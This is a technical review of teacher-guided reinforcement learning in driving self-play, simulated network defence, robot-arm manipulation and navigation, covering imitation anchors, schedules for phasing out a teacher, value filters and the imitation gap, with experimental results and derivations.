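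The clone predicted 97–99% of the actions correctly, but when it drove a random car among replayed traffic, it reached its destination in only 44% of unseen scenes. Its action distribution was also very narrow, with an average entropy of about 0.26 nats on unfamiliar vehicles, equivalent to 1.3 effective actions out of 651.

The student trained by self-play with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and 0 otherwise. The simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road, so that car could no longer earn the reward. The loss weighted PPO by 0.94 and the KL divergence from the clone to the student by 0.06, the best of nine values the researchers tried. They then tested each policy in 10,000 unseen scenes, where it controlled one car and all the others replayed their recorded motion.

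| Policy | Reached destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-only | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play without the clone | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the clone as anchor | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The anchor made less difference in self-play, where copies of the same policy drove all the cars. There, 6.4% of cars trained with the anchor collided, compared with 8.9% of those trained without it. Most of the anchor's benefit therefore appeared when the student drove among unfamiliar drivers. The benefit was also concentrated in a minority of journeys, because 73% of the recorded paths in the training scenes crossed no other vehicle's path. Where paths crossed, 40–65% of the cars trained without the anchor collided with replayed traffic, while the anchored student's collision rate stayed within 5–8 percentage points of its self-play rate.

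The student dropped many of the clone's errors. When each controlled all the cars in the training scenes, the clone left the road 13.1% of the time and the student 3.5%. The student lost its reward when it left the road, so training discouraged this mistake. Some errors survived, and the table shows more off-road events with the anchor than without it. The reward also gave no signal against bad habits that did not affect arrival, so if the clone had learned one, such as blocking junctions harmlessly, the penalty would have preserved it.

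### Scaling up self-play and varying the human data

The 2024 simulator ran about 2,000 steps per second, which limited training to 140 million steps over five days. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator that ran about 390,000 steps per second. Its students trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. *SPACeR* (2025) had anchored self-play to a large model of human driving instead of a small clone. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, that model was slow to run and limited training to a billion steps. Recorded pedestrians and cyclists also took part in the training, so the results do not isolate the anchor's contribution.

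Cornelisse and colleagues consider hand-written rewards such as GIGAFLOW's laborious and brittle. They gave their students 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and nothing else. They also replaced the bicycle model with a simpler description of each action, which records how far the car moves forwards and sideways and how much it turns in a tenth of a second. These numbers come directly from successive positions in the recording. After rounding, the replayed actions completed the route in every scene and stayed within about 10 cm of the recording on average, so the labels were much cleaner than in 2024.

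The researchers trained clones on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. The data again came only from the recording car, which a professional drove by hand. Each clone served as a fixed anchor for a student that started from random behaviour. The penalty was again the KL divergence from clone to student, measured in the states the student visited and given a weight of 0.075.

The table gives results for 10,000 unseen scenes. The student counts as at fault in a collision if it was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The score is the share of journeys that reached the destination without colliding or leaving the road. SMART is a leading imitation model trained on the full dataset without self-play.

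| Human driving used | Collisions in self-play | Collisions, replayed traffic | At fault, replayed traffic | Off-road, replayed traffic | Score, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.967 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.941 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.968 |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.973 |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.976 |
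| 52 days (SMART) | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.654 |

With an anchor built from 30 minutes of human driving, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% of scenes to 0.7%. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share that changed the car's velocity by more than 15 mph, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Together, these changes reduced severe collisions from about 50 in 10,000 scenes to about one.

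The overall score barely changed, however, because the anchor cut the collision rate by 0.7 percentage points but more than doubled the off-road rate, raising it by 0.8 points. Half an hour of data would therefore have helped a designer who cares most about not hitting other people a lot, but not one who considers the two kinds of failure equally bad.

With a clone trained on 10 minutes of human driving, the anchor lowered the score from 0.967 to 0.941. At-fault collisions still fell, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. The 10-minute clone predicted human driving much worse than the 30-minute one, with a loss on unseen data of 15.7 compared with 5.3, and a clone trained on too little data can push a student towards bad actions in unfamiliar states.

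Subtracting the at-fault collision rate from the total gives the rate of collisions that were not the student's fault: 0.6% without an anchor, 2.5% with 10 minutes of data and 1.3% with 30 minutes. Anchored students drive more slowly, and a replayed car cannot brake for a slower car in front, so the test itself may cause some of the extra collisions. The slower pace may also explain part of the fall in at-fault collisions, since a slower car is less likely to run into the vehicle ahead.

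### How much data the anchor needed

Most of the benefit came from the first 30 minutes of data. More data did not reduce at-fault collisions further, and the score rose by only 0.008 between 30 minutes and 30 hours. Part of that rise may be due to chance, because the reported margins are about ±0.005 and the settings list a single random seed.

Cornelisse and colleagues calculate that 30 minutes is 2,500 times less than the full dataset, but this counts only the demonstrations. The students also took their maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, and this information mattered a great deal. With the same 30-minute anchor but only 10 scenes for self-play, the at-fault rate was 14%. This information also comes from real traffic, though it is easier to collect than good recordings of how people drive.

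Half an hour of driving is also unlikely to cover rare conventions. If a situation arises at random once an hour on average, there is a 61% chance that 30 minutes of driving contains no example of it. This gap would hardly affect the average collision rate, because the test scenes would rarely contain the situation either. The result is therefore better evidence about everyday habits, such as pace and spacing, than about behaviour in rare situations, such as meeting an ambulance.

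### Why a weak penalty can change so much

The 30-minute clone drove poorly, scoring 0.37 among replayed traffic, while the student anchored to it scored 0.97. The earlier two-action calculation helps explain how a student can learn useful habits from such a clone without copying its crashes. With a hard label, the student always follows the teacher if the rival action's advantage $\Delta$ is at most $\lambda$, and otherwise follows it with probability $\lambda/\Delta$.

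Suppose the clone's preferred action is certain to cause a crash and another action leads to the destination. The rewards are −1 and 1, so $\Delta$ is about 2 before discounting. With $\lambda = 0.075$, the student would choose the clone's action about 4% of the time. At the start of self-play, by contrast, the cars have not settled on a side of the road, so $\Delta$ between left and right is close to zero, and even a weak penalty can determine which convention the population adopts. Once the other cars drive on one side, a student has a strong reason to do the same, so later experience reinforces the convention.

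Speed is a less obvious example. Nobody chose to reward drivers for hurrying, but the study's discount factor of 0.99 per step does so, because a reward of 1 is worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. Students without an anchor finished in 38 steps on average, and anchored students took 64. Arriving one step earlier adds less than 0.01 to the discounted reward, so a penalty of 0.075 can outweigh the incentive at each step. The recordings last 90 steps, which suggests that the anchored students still hurried somewhat. This calculation is only a rough guide to what PPO does in practice.

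*TerraZero* (2026) objects that Human-Regularized PPO ties behaviour to the recorded demonstrations and prevents self-play from exploring freely beyond them. This is a real drawback if the reward covers everything that matters, but when the reward omits driving conventions, free exploration produces cars that give way on the main road. The large gap between the clones' scores and the students' also suggests that the demonstrations constrained the students only fairly loosely at these regularization weights.

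### Testing compatibility when the traffic does not react

Replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the student does. They can't give way or otherwise react, so the test measures whether a student fits around human behaviour, but not how people would respond to it. A policy can even do well by learning to avoid cars that don't react. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against replayed traffic, at-fault collisions in that traffic fell to 0.2–0.3%, lower than for any anchored student, but the same policies had collision rates of 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves. The anchored students could not have learned to exploit replayed cars, because they met none in training.

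The 2024 study has a similar result. Among replayed cars, anchored students trained by self-play reached their destinations more often than students trained against the recordings (76.3% compared with 72.7%), but they also collided more often (14.7% compared with 11.4%).

In a second kind of test, the other cars react. They are controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule that keeps each car in the centre of its lane and adjusts its speed to keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. Cornelisse and colleagues ran their students against both kinds of traffic in the 200 scenes where the recording car's path crossed the most other paths.

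| Human driving used | At fault, replayed | At fault, IDM | Score, replayed | Score, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% | 0.908 | 0.893 |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% | 0.923 | 0.883 |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.931 | 0.890 |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 0.935 | 0.890 |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 0.949 | 0.908 |

The anchor helped less against cars that react. The 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions by 1.0 percentage point in IDM traffic, compared with 2.3 points in replayed traffic, and the 3-hour anchor made almost no difference. The IDM score improved only with 30 hours of data. In students trained on 10,000 scenes instead of 50,000, the 30-minute anchor did not reduce at-fault collisions with IDM cars (3.5% with it and 3.2% without). The margins on these rates are about 0.4 points, so the small differences mean little, but the benefit in replayed traffic clearly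 does not carry over in full to IDM traffic.

This could mean that the anchor taught less about human conventions than the first test suggests. It could also mean that considerate driving brings little advantage in IDM traffic, because the cars brake for anyone who pulls in front and aggressive driving rarely has bad consequences. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks that rely on IDM alone because its cars are predictable and cooperative.

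Their own results confirm that self-play students adapt too closely to their partners. Without an anchor, at-fault collisions were close to zero when students drove among copies of themselves and about ten times as frequent among IDM cars. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap, and neither did a richer reward with terms for comfort and lane-keeping. They think GIGAFLOW's random reward weights may work better but require a lot of training. They also built aggressive, normal and cautious traffic for testing, which would challenge the anchored students more than IDM does.

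The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures realism by scoring how well simulated speeds, distances and positions on the road match those in recorded human driving. The students of Cornelisse and colleagues scored 0.680 without an anchor and 0.725 with one based on 30 minutes of data, and more data did not help. SMART scored 0.755 despite its higher collision rates, so a higher realism score does not necessarily mean safer driving. Distelzweig and colleagues found that the recordings themselves scored 0.80 in their tests. If a similar ceiling applies here, the anchor closed a little over a third of the gap between the unanchored students and the recordings.

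The average error along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and the average sideways error fell from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. The anchored students therefore chose more humanlike paths, but the larger change was in their pace. These measures are less independent than the collision rates, because the penalty trains the students to act like the recorded drivers.

The evidence on giving way is weaker. Cornelisse and colleagues report from videos that anchored students yield at junctions, keep larger gaps and avoid cutting in, but they did not count how often the correct car went first. Their students observe lanes and road edges but not traffic lights or signs, so the study cannot show whether an anchor would fix the behaviour at Tartu's give-way lines. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest testing the policies alongside human drivers in virtual reality, where each could respond to the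 other.

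## Network defence and robot arms: how long the teacher should guide

The driving students trained with the same imitation weight from start to finish. Many engineers instead use a teacher only at the beginning, because a permanent imitation loss can keep a student's behaviour close to that of a mediocre teacher. Researchers have tried several ways of deciding when to stop using the teacher, both in defending computer networks and in controlling robot arms.

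### Four ways to use a teacher's advice

In CAGE Challenge 2, an attacker and a defender compete over a simulated office network (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023). The network has 13 computers, or hosts, in three groups separated by firewalls. The attacker has to take over several hosts in turn to get from an employee's computer to the operational server (*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*, 2026). The defender can inspect a host, remove malware from it or restore it from a clean copy, but restoring a host interrupts its service.

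Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, compared four ways to use a teacher in this environment. Their teacher was a reinforcement-learning agent trained for only 100 episodes so that students could outperform it. It recommended an action in each state the student reached. The students learned with PPO and updated their policies every eight episodes, a period the researchers call a training interval. Each result is an average over ten runs of 500 episodes.

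Two of the methods made no noticeable difference. One appended the recommendation to the student's observations, but the students showed no sign of connecting this input with the matching action. The other added 2.5 to the reward when the student took the recommended action and 1 when it took a different action on the same host.

Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, had more success with bonuses. They asked a language model for advice once every ten batches of experience, and only about hosts to which an intrusion had just spread. The student earned a bonus of at most 0.01 for following the advice or taking a related action. Against an attacker that heads straight for the operational server, the student's average reward after 100,000 steps was −61.3, compared with −89.7 for plain PPO. After 300,000 steps the averages were closer, at −17.9 and −21.5. Some of the gain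 may not come from the language model, because the student also earned the full bonus for restoring any newly compromised host that the advice had left out.

Action masking, the third method in the 2025 comparison, changes which actions the student tries. Before the student sampled an action, Tholl and colleagues multiplied the probability of every action except the recommended one by a factor $c$, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. If the student's own probability for the recommended action is $p$, the masked probability is

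$$\frac{p}{p + c\,(1-p)}$$

In the first interval $c$ was 0, so the student always did what the teacher recommended. After that, $c$ rose by 0.25 per interval until it reached 1, when the mask no longer had any effect. The students' rewards started at about 50 but fell to about 40 as the mask faded.

Masking makes a student behave like the teacher before it has learned to, which may explain why even a gradual schedule can end in a sudden drop in reward. Under the formula, if the student has learned to give the recommended action a probability of 0.5, raising $c$ from 0 to 0.25 lowers the masked probability from 1 to 0.8. If the student still gives it a probability of 0.01, the same change lowers the masked probability from 1 to 0.04. A looser mask, which allowed any action on the recommended host, gave lower rewards at first and a smaller drop later.

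### A decaying imitation loss

The fourth method was an imitation loss with hard labels. The researchers weighted it by $\lambda$ and the reinforcement-learning loss by $1-\lambda$. The weight $\lambda$ started at 1, so the policy learned only from the teacher for the first eight episodes. This stage resembles DAgger because the teacher labelled states that the student itself had reached. In one version, the researchers then cut $\lambda$ by 0.25 every eight episodes, so it reached zero after about 32 episodes. In the other, they stopped the imitation loss abruptly after 24 episodes. While the teacher was guiding the student, they also raised the entropy bonus coefficient from 0.005 by 0.0005 every eight episodes, so that the student would try actions the teacher had not recommended. Afterwards they gradually lowered it.

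Both versions played as well as the teacher by about episode 20. The baseline, PPO without a teacher, took until about episode 110 to match the teacher, but it had caught up with the guided students by about episode 180.

The teacher therefore sped up learning but did not improve the final policy. The teacher had itself trained for 100 episodes, so teacher and student together needed about 120 episodes to reach a level that the baseline reached in 110. The method saves training only if the teacher already exists. It may still be worthwhile if early mistakes do serious harm, as they would on a live network.

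The comparison is a weak test of the two stopping rules because the students had reached the teacher's level before either rule removed the imitation loss. It also gives no information about external requirements, because the teacher had learned from the same environment as its students and had no obvious way to know about anything the reward omitted.

### Overconfidence after the hand-over

In a follow-up study, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained agent with an eight-billion-parameter language model that had been adapted to cybersecurity but needed no training in the environment. They combined masking with the imitation loss, kept both at full strength for 32 episodes and phased them out by episode 64.

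With hard labels, the student became extremely confident in its choice of action. In one example, a student trained only on the teacher's advice for 80 episodes gave one action a probability of 99.96%, while an agent that had trained alone for 10,000 episodes gave its most likely action 55%. If the student were that confident in every state, it would try a different action about once in 2,500 steps, giving reinforcement learning very little experience of other actions to learn from. The student's rewards also varied much more between runs than the baseline's at some stages of training.

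The researchers then built soft labels from the probabilities that the language model gave to each action and each host. After the hand-over, students trained on these labels averaged a reward of about 68, compared with 59 for those trained on hard labels. The soft-label version also sampled its masked actions from the language model's distribution, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The soft-label students began at a reward of about 55, compared with 25 for the baseline, which needed about 4,800 episodes to catch up. Final performance was again similar.

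### Block stacking and the value filter

In robotics, a teacher can enable a student to learn a task that it would not learn alone. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. In the hardest version, the student earned a reward only when every block was in place, and random movements almost never grasp a block.

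The student's policy was trained to choose actions to which its critic assigned high values, while an imitation loss penalised the squared difference between its actions and the demonstrated ones. With three blocks, the student succeeded in 99% of attempts, compared with 1% for a clone and 0% for reinforcement learning alone. A clone followed by reinforcement learning also reached only 1%, because updates based on an untrained critic ruined the clone almost immediately.

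Nair and colleagues also removed the imitation loss while leaving the demonstrations in the student's training data. The student then took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks, and it never completed the longer tasks. In one of these, stacking four blocks, the reward rose with each block placed. The student placed one block and stopped, apparently because another attempt might knock over the stack. When the imitation loss was included, it pushed the student to continue.

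An imitation loss that never goes away would also make the student copy the demonstrators' mistakes, such as dropping blocks. Nair and colleagues therefore applied it only where the critic preferred the demonstrated action:

$$L = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \;\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\,\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the demonstrated action in state $s_i$, $\pi(s_i)$ is the student's action, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. This *value filter* is a simple imitation weight that varies by state. It needs no timetable for phasing out imitation, because imitation ends in each state once the student has found a better action. The filter sped up learning with three blocks but gave mixed results on longer tasks, for which the researchers had the resources for only one or two runs per method.

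### An imperfect controller as a guide

Bøhn, Moe and Johansen (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance*, replaced the recordings with simple hand-written controllers that could label any state. One controller moved the hand over a block, lowered the hand and closed the gripper, and succeeded in every test of picking up and placing a block. Another had to slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach and succeeded in only 21% of tests. The controllers influenced exploration through the imitation loss, which drew the student towards states where it could earn a reward. They did not operate the arm while the student was learning.

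Bøhn and colleagues found two faults in the value filter. First, it compares taking the controller's action with taking the student's, assuming that the student acts from then on in both cases. When an action lasts a fraction of a second, the true difference is tiny and errors in the critic can easily hide it. Second, the student is trained to favour the actions the critic rates highest, including those it overrates. An untrained critic therefore tends to rate the student's actions higher just when the student most needs help. In their experiments, the original filter often selected few of the controller's actions at first and later settled at 30–50% of them, which is roughly the opposite of what a designer would want.

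Their corrected filter compares the return if the controller acts now and continues with the return if the student does. Using $G$ for the guiding controller, the condition becomes

$$Q^G(s, a_G) > Q^\pi(s, \pi(s))$$

The difference between two whole courses of action is larger and easier to detect, although it no longer shows which action caused it. The method also needs a separate estimate of the controller's returns, which took fewer than 100,000 steps to learn. With the corrected filter, students imitated a good controller more than a poor one, and imitated less as they improved. They did considerably better at picking and placing than with the original filter, and about equally well at pushing and sliding.

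The same study tested a fixed schedule that reduced the imitation weight to zero over 500,000 steps. Students on this schedule generally made the fastest start because they copied everything. They matched the filters at pushing and did slightly worse at picking and placing, but only one of five runs had any success at sliding. The researchers deliberately used one schedule for all three tasks, so the result shows that a schedule needs tuning but doesn't show that a well-tuned one would do worse than the filters. Without a controller, hardly any student succeeded at any of the tasks, though Bøhn and colleagues note that earlier projects had solved them without one by using far more computing power.

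They also warn that a student that starts near the controller may miss a better policy that lies beyond a region of worse ones.

### Copying only the direction

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into a robot movement. Such models can attempt many tasks but are slow and often imprecise. *Refined Policy Distillation* (Jülg, Burgard and Walter, 2025) used one as a teacher, querying it at every step of training and penalising the squared difference between its action and the student's. The teacher picked up a cube in 9% of attempts, while the student reached about 80%, even though the penalty stayed in place throughout. Permanent imitation therefore does not always limit a student to its teacher's level. But a different loss, which maximised the likelihood of the teacher's actions, also made the student's actions less and less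 random, and that student barely improved on the teacher.

Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, argue against exact matching when advice is occasional. They query the model at no more than 20% of steps and spread each suggested movement over several of the student's shorter steps. The size of the resulting targets may not suit a controller that runs at a different speed, and an imprecise teacher is a poor guide to fine corrections anyway. Their loss therefore compares only directions:

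$$1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}$$

The student's movement is $x$ and the teacher's is $y$. If the teacher suggests 4 cm to the right and the student moves 1 cm to the right, this loss is 0, whereas the squared error is 9. A movement at right angles to the suggestion has a loss of 1, and one in the opposite direction has a loss of 2. The method applies the loss separately to changes in position and rotation and leaves the gripper to the student.

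As the average reward improves, the method queries the teacher less often and lowers the imitation weight. Once the reward has risen steadily and the measure of improvement passes 3, the method stops using the teacher permanently. The researchers chose 3 because this measure hovered around 2 in runs that were stuck.

They tested the method on nine simulated tasks, most of them with deliberately simplified rewards. Within a fixed number of steps per task, the students reached an average success rate of 78%, compared with 35% for the same method with exact matching and 34% for plain PPO. Exact matching did better on one pick-and-place task (87% to 39%), but the 39% has a confidence interval from 0 to 94%, so the difference could be due to chance. On a real arm, students trained in simulation lifted a cube in 70% of trials and placed it correctly in 80%, compared with 47% and 40% for a vision-language-action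 model. The students turned a peg upright in only 20% of trials.

The case against exact matching seems to apply mainly when guidance is brief. Moroncelli and colleagues used occasional exact matching throughout training on four tasks with episodes ten times as long, and success averaged 40%, compared with 0% for plain PPO. They did not try the direction-only loss on these tasks.

Ignoring the size of a movement also discards information. If a teacher moves slowly near people and the reward does not account for speed, a student that copies only directions cannot learn to do the same. In the driving experiments, human data changed the students' pace more than anything else, and this loss leaves out that kind of habit.

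### When only the teacher respects a requirement

If the reward is correct, the choice between these stopping rules is largely practical. A fixed schedule is the simplest, but its length has to suit the task. A value filter adapts to the quality of the teacher, but it needs good estimates of return. Querying the teacher only occasionally makes it feasible to use a slow one. A reward trigger can end the guidance early, but a threshold such as 3 has to be chosen again whenever the scale of the reward changes.

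A student can surpass its teacher only if it is free to depart from the teacher's example, but that freedom also lets it abandon any requirement that the reward omits and only the example conveyed. By the earlier two-action calculation, once the imitation weight reaches zero, any advantage in reward, however small, will make the student break the requirement. A habit that doesn't reduce the reward may last longer, though it can still drift after imitation ends, as happened in power station scheduling.

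Rules that adapt to the reward can make this worse. Suppose the teacher in a network defence task restores a compromised database server that the reward does not cover. In CAGE Challenge 2, each restoration carries a 1-point penalty, so a critic trained on this reward would normally rate the restoration below doing nothing. The value filter would then switch off imitation where the teacher's action meets a requirement missing from the reward. A trigger based on reward improvement has a similar fault, because it removes the teacher without checking whether the student has learned to protect the database. A fixed schedule does not single out such decisions, but it still ends the teacher's guidance.

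Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, created almost this situation. They modified CAGE Challenge 2 so that the reward left out three critical servers, which handled logins, a database and a public website. An agent trained with PPO earned the highest reward of all the methods but never acted to protect those servers. The result shows that the reward favours leaving them unprotected, so a student is likely to drift towards doing so once its teacher has gone. The experiment did not test that drift directly, because the PPO agent had no teacher.

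Their remedy keeps a second policy in use after training. This policy gives higher probability to actions that protect the critical servers, and the defender draws its actions from a mixture:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a)$$

Unlike an imitation loss, the mixture guarantees that an action's probability is at least $\alpha$ times what the second policy gives it, however much the action reduces the reward. With $\alpha = 1$, nearly every action served the chosen security goal, but the defender earned less reward. With $\alpha = 0.5$, about half of the actions did.

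A version that switched to the second policy only after an attack on a critical server also served the goal in about half of its steps. On the 16-host network, it limited breaches of confidentiality about as well as using the second policy all the time. But it always reacted one step late because it had to detect the damage first. The researchers also tried adding the requirement to the reward as a bonus. This worked well with 16 hosts, where 91% of actions served the goal, but had far less effect on the largest networks, which had up to 61 hosts.

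Keeping a second policy helps only if that policy satisfies the requirement. In two of Jülg and colleagues' tasks, the robot was supposed to move a cube with a tool. The teacher, which had not trained on these tasks, pushed or pulled the cube directly, and the sparse reward depended only on where the cube ended up. The students also learned to move the cube without the tool. Mujtaba and colleagues avoided this problem by specifying which servers mattered and scoring each action accordingly. When nobody can write such a score, a clone of a careful operator could serve as the second policy, but their experiments did not test one.

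## Navigation: teachers that see what the student cannot

A teacher can do its task perfectly and still be a poor one to copy if it acts on information the student will not have. This is common in navigation. Engineers usually use a simulator to train a robot to navigate a house by camera. In the simulator, a short program can use the floor plan to compute the shortest path from any position. The program is a convenient teacher because it is fast and can label any state. But it never looks into a room to see what is there, because it already has that information from the floor plan.

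Weihs, Jain and colleagues named this problem the *imitation gap* in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020). The gap is the difference between the teacher's policy and the best copy possible with the student's information. Newer methods use other approaches, but the paper's account of the cause still holds.

### Four doors, three of them a gamble

In an example called Poisoned Doors, the student faces four doors. Door 1 gives a reward of 1 if the student enters the right code on its keypad, and 0 otherwise. The code has ten digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and stays the same in every episode. Doors 2, 3 and 4 need no code. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and the good door changes at random from episode to episode. The teacher always opens the good door, but the student has no way to tell which one it is.

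The teacher's labels name door 2 in a third of the episodes, door 3 in a third and door 4 in a third. A student that copies them as well as it can therefore picks among the three at random, for an expected return of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot(-2) = -\tfrac{2}{3}$$

The student could get a reward of 1 by entering the code at door 1, but the teacher always has a better option and so never opens that door, which means more demonstrations would not help.

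Reinforcement learning after cloning should in principle repair this, but the clone is a poor starting point. If it gives door 1 a probability of 0.001, it tries that door about once in 1,000 episodes, whereas a student that starts by choosing doors at random tries it once in four. The untrained student soon learns that entering a wrong code, which gives a reward of 0, is better than an average loss of two-thirds. The clone can't learn this until it tries door 1 more often. In Weihs and colleagues' experiments, PPO alone ended at 0, while the best method that cloned first and then used PPO ended at −0.17.

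Neither score is evidence that the students found the code. There are 59,049 possible codes, and a student that spent all 300,000 training steps entering random ones would have had about a 37% chance of finding the right one at least once. A clone's narrow exploration helped in power station scheduling because the student could also follow the teacher's schedules, but here it keeps the student away from the door that needs the code, which is the only one worth opening.

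### The student learns an average

The same thing happens whenever a student trained with cross-entropy cannot tell some states apart. Let $f(s)$ be what the student observes in state $s$. The student must use the same probabilities $p(a \mid o)$ in every state with observation $o$, so $\ln p(a \mid o)$ is a constant when the loss is averaged over those states. Their expected loss is

$$-\sum_a \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \,\middle|\, f(s)=o\right]\ln p(a \mid o)$$

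This is the cross-entropy with a single soft label, the average of the teacher's labels over those states, so the student learns that average:

$$p(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \,\middle|\, f(s)=o\right]$$

Weihs and colleagues call this result policy averaging, with each state weighted by how often it occurs in training. The proof already assumes that the student can represent any policy based on its observations and that training finds the minimum, so a larger network would not avoid the problem. Spread-out labels were useful in the power grid because they marked several actions as nearly equally good in the same state, whereas the spread in Poisoned Doors comes from averaging over states the student cannot tell apart, and every action in the mixture loses on average.

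In a second example, the student has to search for the goal. It starts in the middle of a corridor that runs from −10 to 10, with the goal at one end, and sees only one step in each direction. A sensible student walks one way until it sees the end and turns back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it, so it goes left in half the episodes and right in the other half. A student that copies the teacher therefore moves left or right with probability 0.5 at each step until it sees an end. This random walk takes 81 steps on average, and the whole trip takes about 91.

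Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version, varying how far the teacher and the student could see. Clones performed nearly as well as possible when both could see equally far. They were much slower when the teacher could see even slightly farther than the student, although the largest differences in range did not always give the worst results.

### Imitating only where a copy is possible

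ADVISOR estimates in each state whether the student could reproduce the teacher's action. The student imitates the teacher in states where it could, and learns from the reward in the rest.

The student's network gets a second output head, which shares the lower layers with the main policy but trains only to imitate the teacher. The student acts with its main head, and the teacher labels each state it visits. ADVISOR then measures the KL divergence $d(s)$ from the teacher's probabilities to those of the imitating head. If that head cannot predict the teacher even though it does nothing else, the student probably lacks the information. The distance sets a weight

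$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}$$

and the weight divides the main head's training between the two losses:

$$L(s) = w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}}(s) + \left(1-w(s)\right)L_{\text{RL}}(s)$$

If the teacher always names one action and the imitating head gives that action probability $q$, the distance is $-\ln q$ and the weight is $q^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.96, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.66, and a probability of one-third gives 0.01. With $\alpha = 32$, the largest value in the small-scale experiments, a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.03.

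In Poisoned Doors, the imitating head can never predict the teacher's choice of door with more than one-third accuracy, so the student learns that choice from the reward, which favours door 1. At the keypad, the head can learn to predict the next digit because the code is the same in every episode. The teacher's labels there probably explain how ADVISOR reached an average return of 1, the most a student can earn without knowing the good door.

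The imitating head learns at the same time as the main head, so early in training the imitation weight is low even where copying would work. Weihs and colleagues suggest predicting how accurate the imitating head will eventually become, though this would make the method more complicated.

### Tests in mazes and simulated homes

Eight of the tests used grid mazes, four with lava that ended the episode on contact and four with ordinary walls. The teacher was a shortest-path program. In one variant, the teacher's labels became random within 10 steps of the goal. In two others, the maze was dark, and the student had to use a switch to see anything. The teacher never used the switch because it did not need light.

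The table gives returns for Poisoned Doors and the lava mazes, where the maximum is 1. Each figure is the expected best result from ten random choices of settings such as the learning rate. Each imitation column shows the best of three methods, and the last column shows the best of four versions of ADVISOR.

| Task | PPO alone | Imitation alone | Imitation, then PPO | Basic ADVISOR | Best ADVISOR version |
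|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| Lava maze | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Lava, corrupted teacher | 0 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Lava, light stays on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lava, light lasts one step | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With the corrupted teacher, imitation alone scored 0.02, while the best version of ADVISOR, which learns from recorded demonstrations and alternates with PPO, scored 0.94. Basic ADVISOR scored 0.80, only slightly more than imitation followed by PPO. No network can predict random labels, so the imitation weight stays low near the goal and the agent learns mainly from the reward there.

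No single version did well everywhere. The demonstration version also scored 0.96 in the ordinary lava maze but almost completely failed in the dark ones. Basic ADVISOR worked in the dark mazes but scored only 0.18 in the ordinary one, where a plain clone followed by PPO reached 0.94. An engineer would therefore need to know which problem was present before choosing a version. The pattern was similar in the wall mazes, though the differences were smaller. In the three altered variants, ADVISOR scored 0.31–0.45 and the best other method scored 0.11–0.18.

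Two larger tests used realistic simulated homes. In PointGoal navigation, the student receives camera images and the direction and distance to a target. After 50 million steps, ADVISOR reached the target in 88.2% of trials in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning alone, 76.7% for imitation alone and 78.2% for a fixed mixture of the two losses. Its routes were also shorter. The average efficiency of a successful route, calculated here by dividing the study's path-weighted success score by its success rate, was about 87% for ADVISOR and 69% for reinforcement learning alone.

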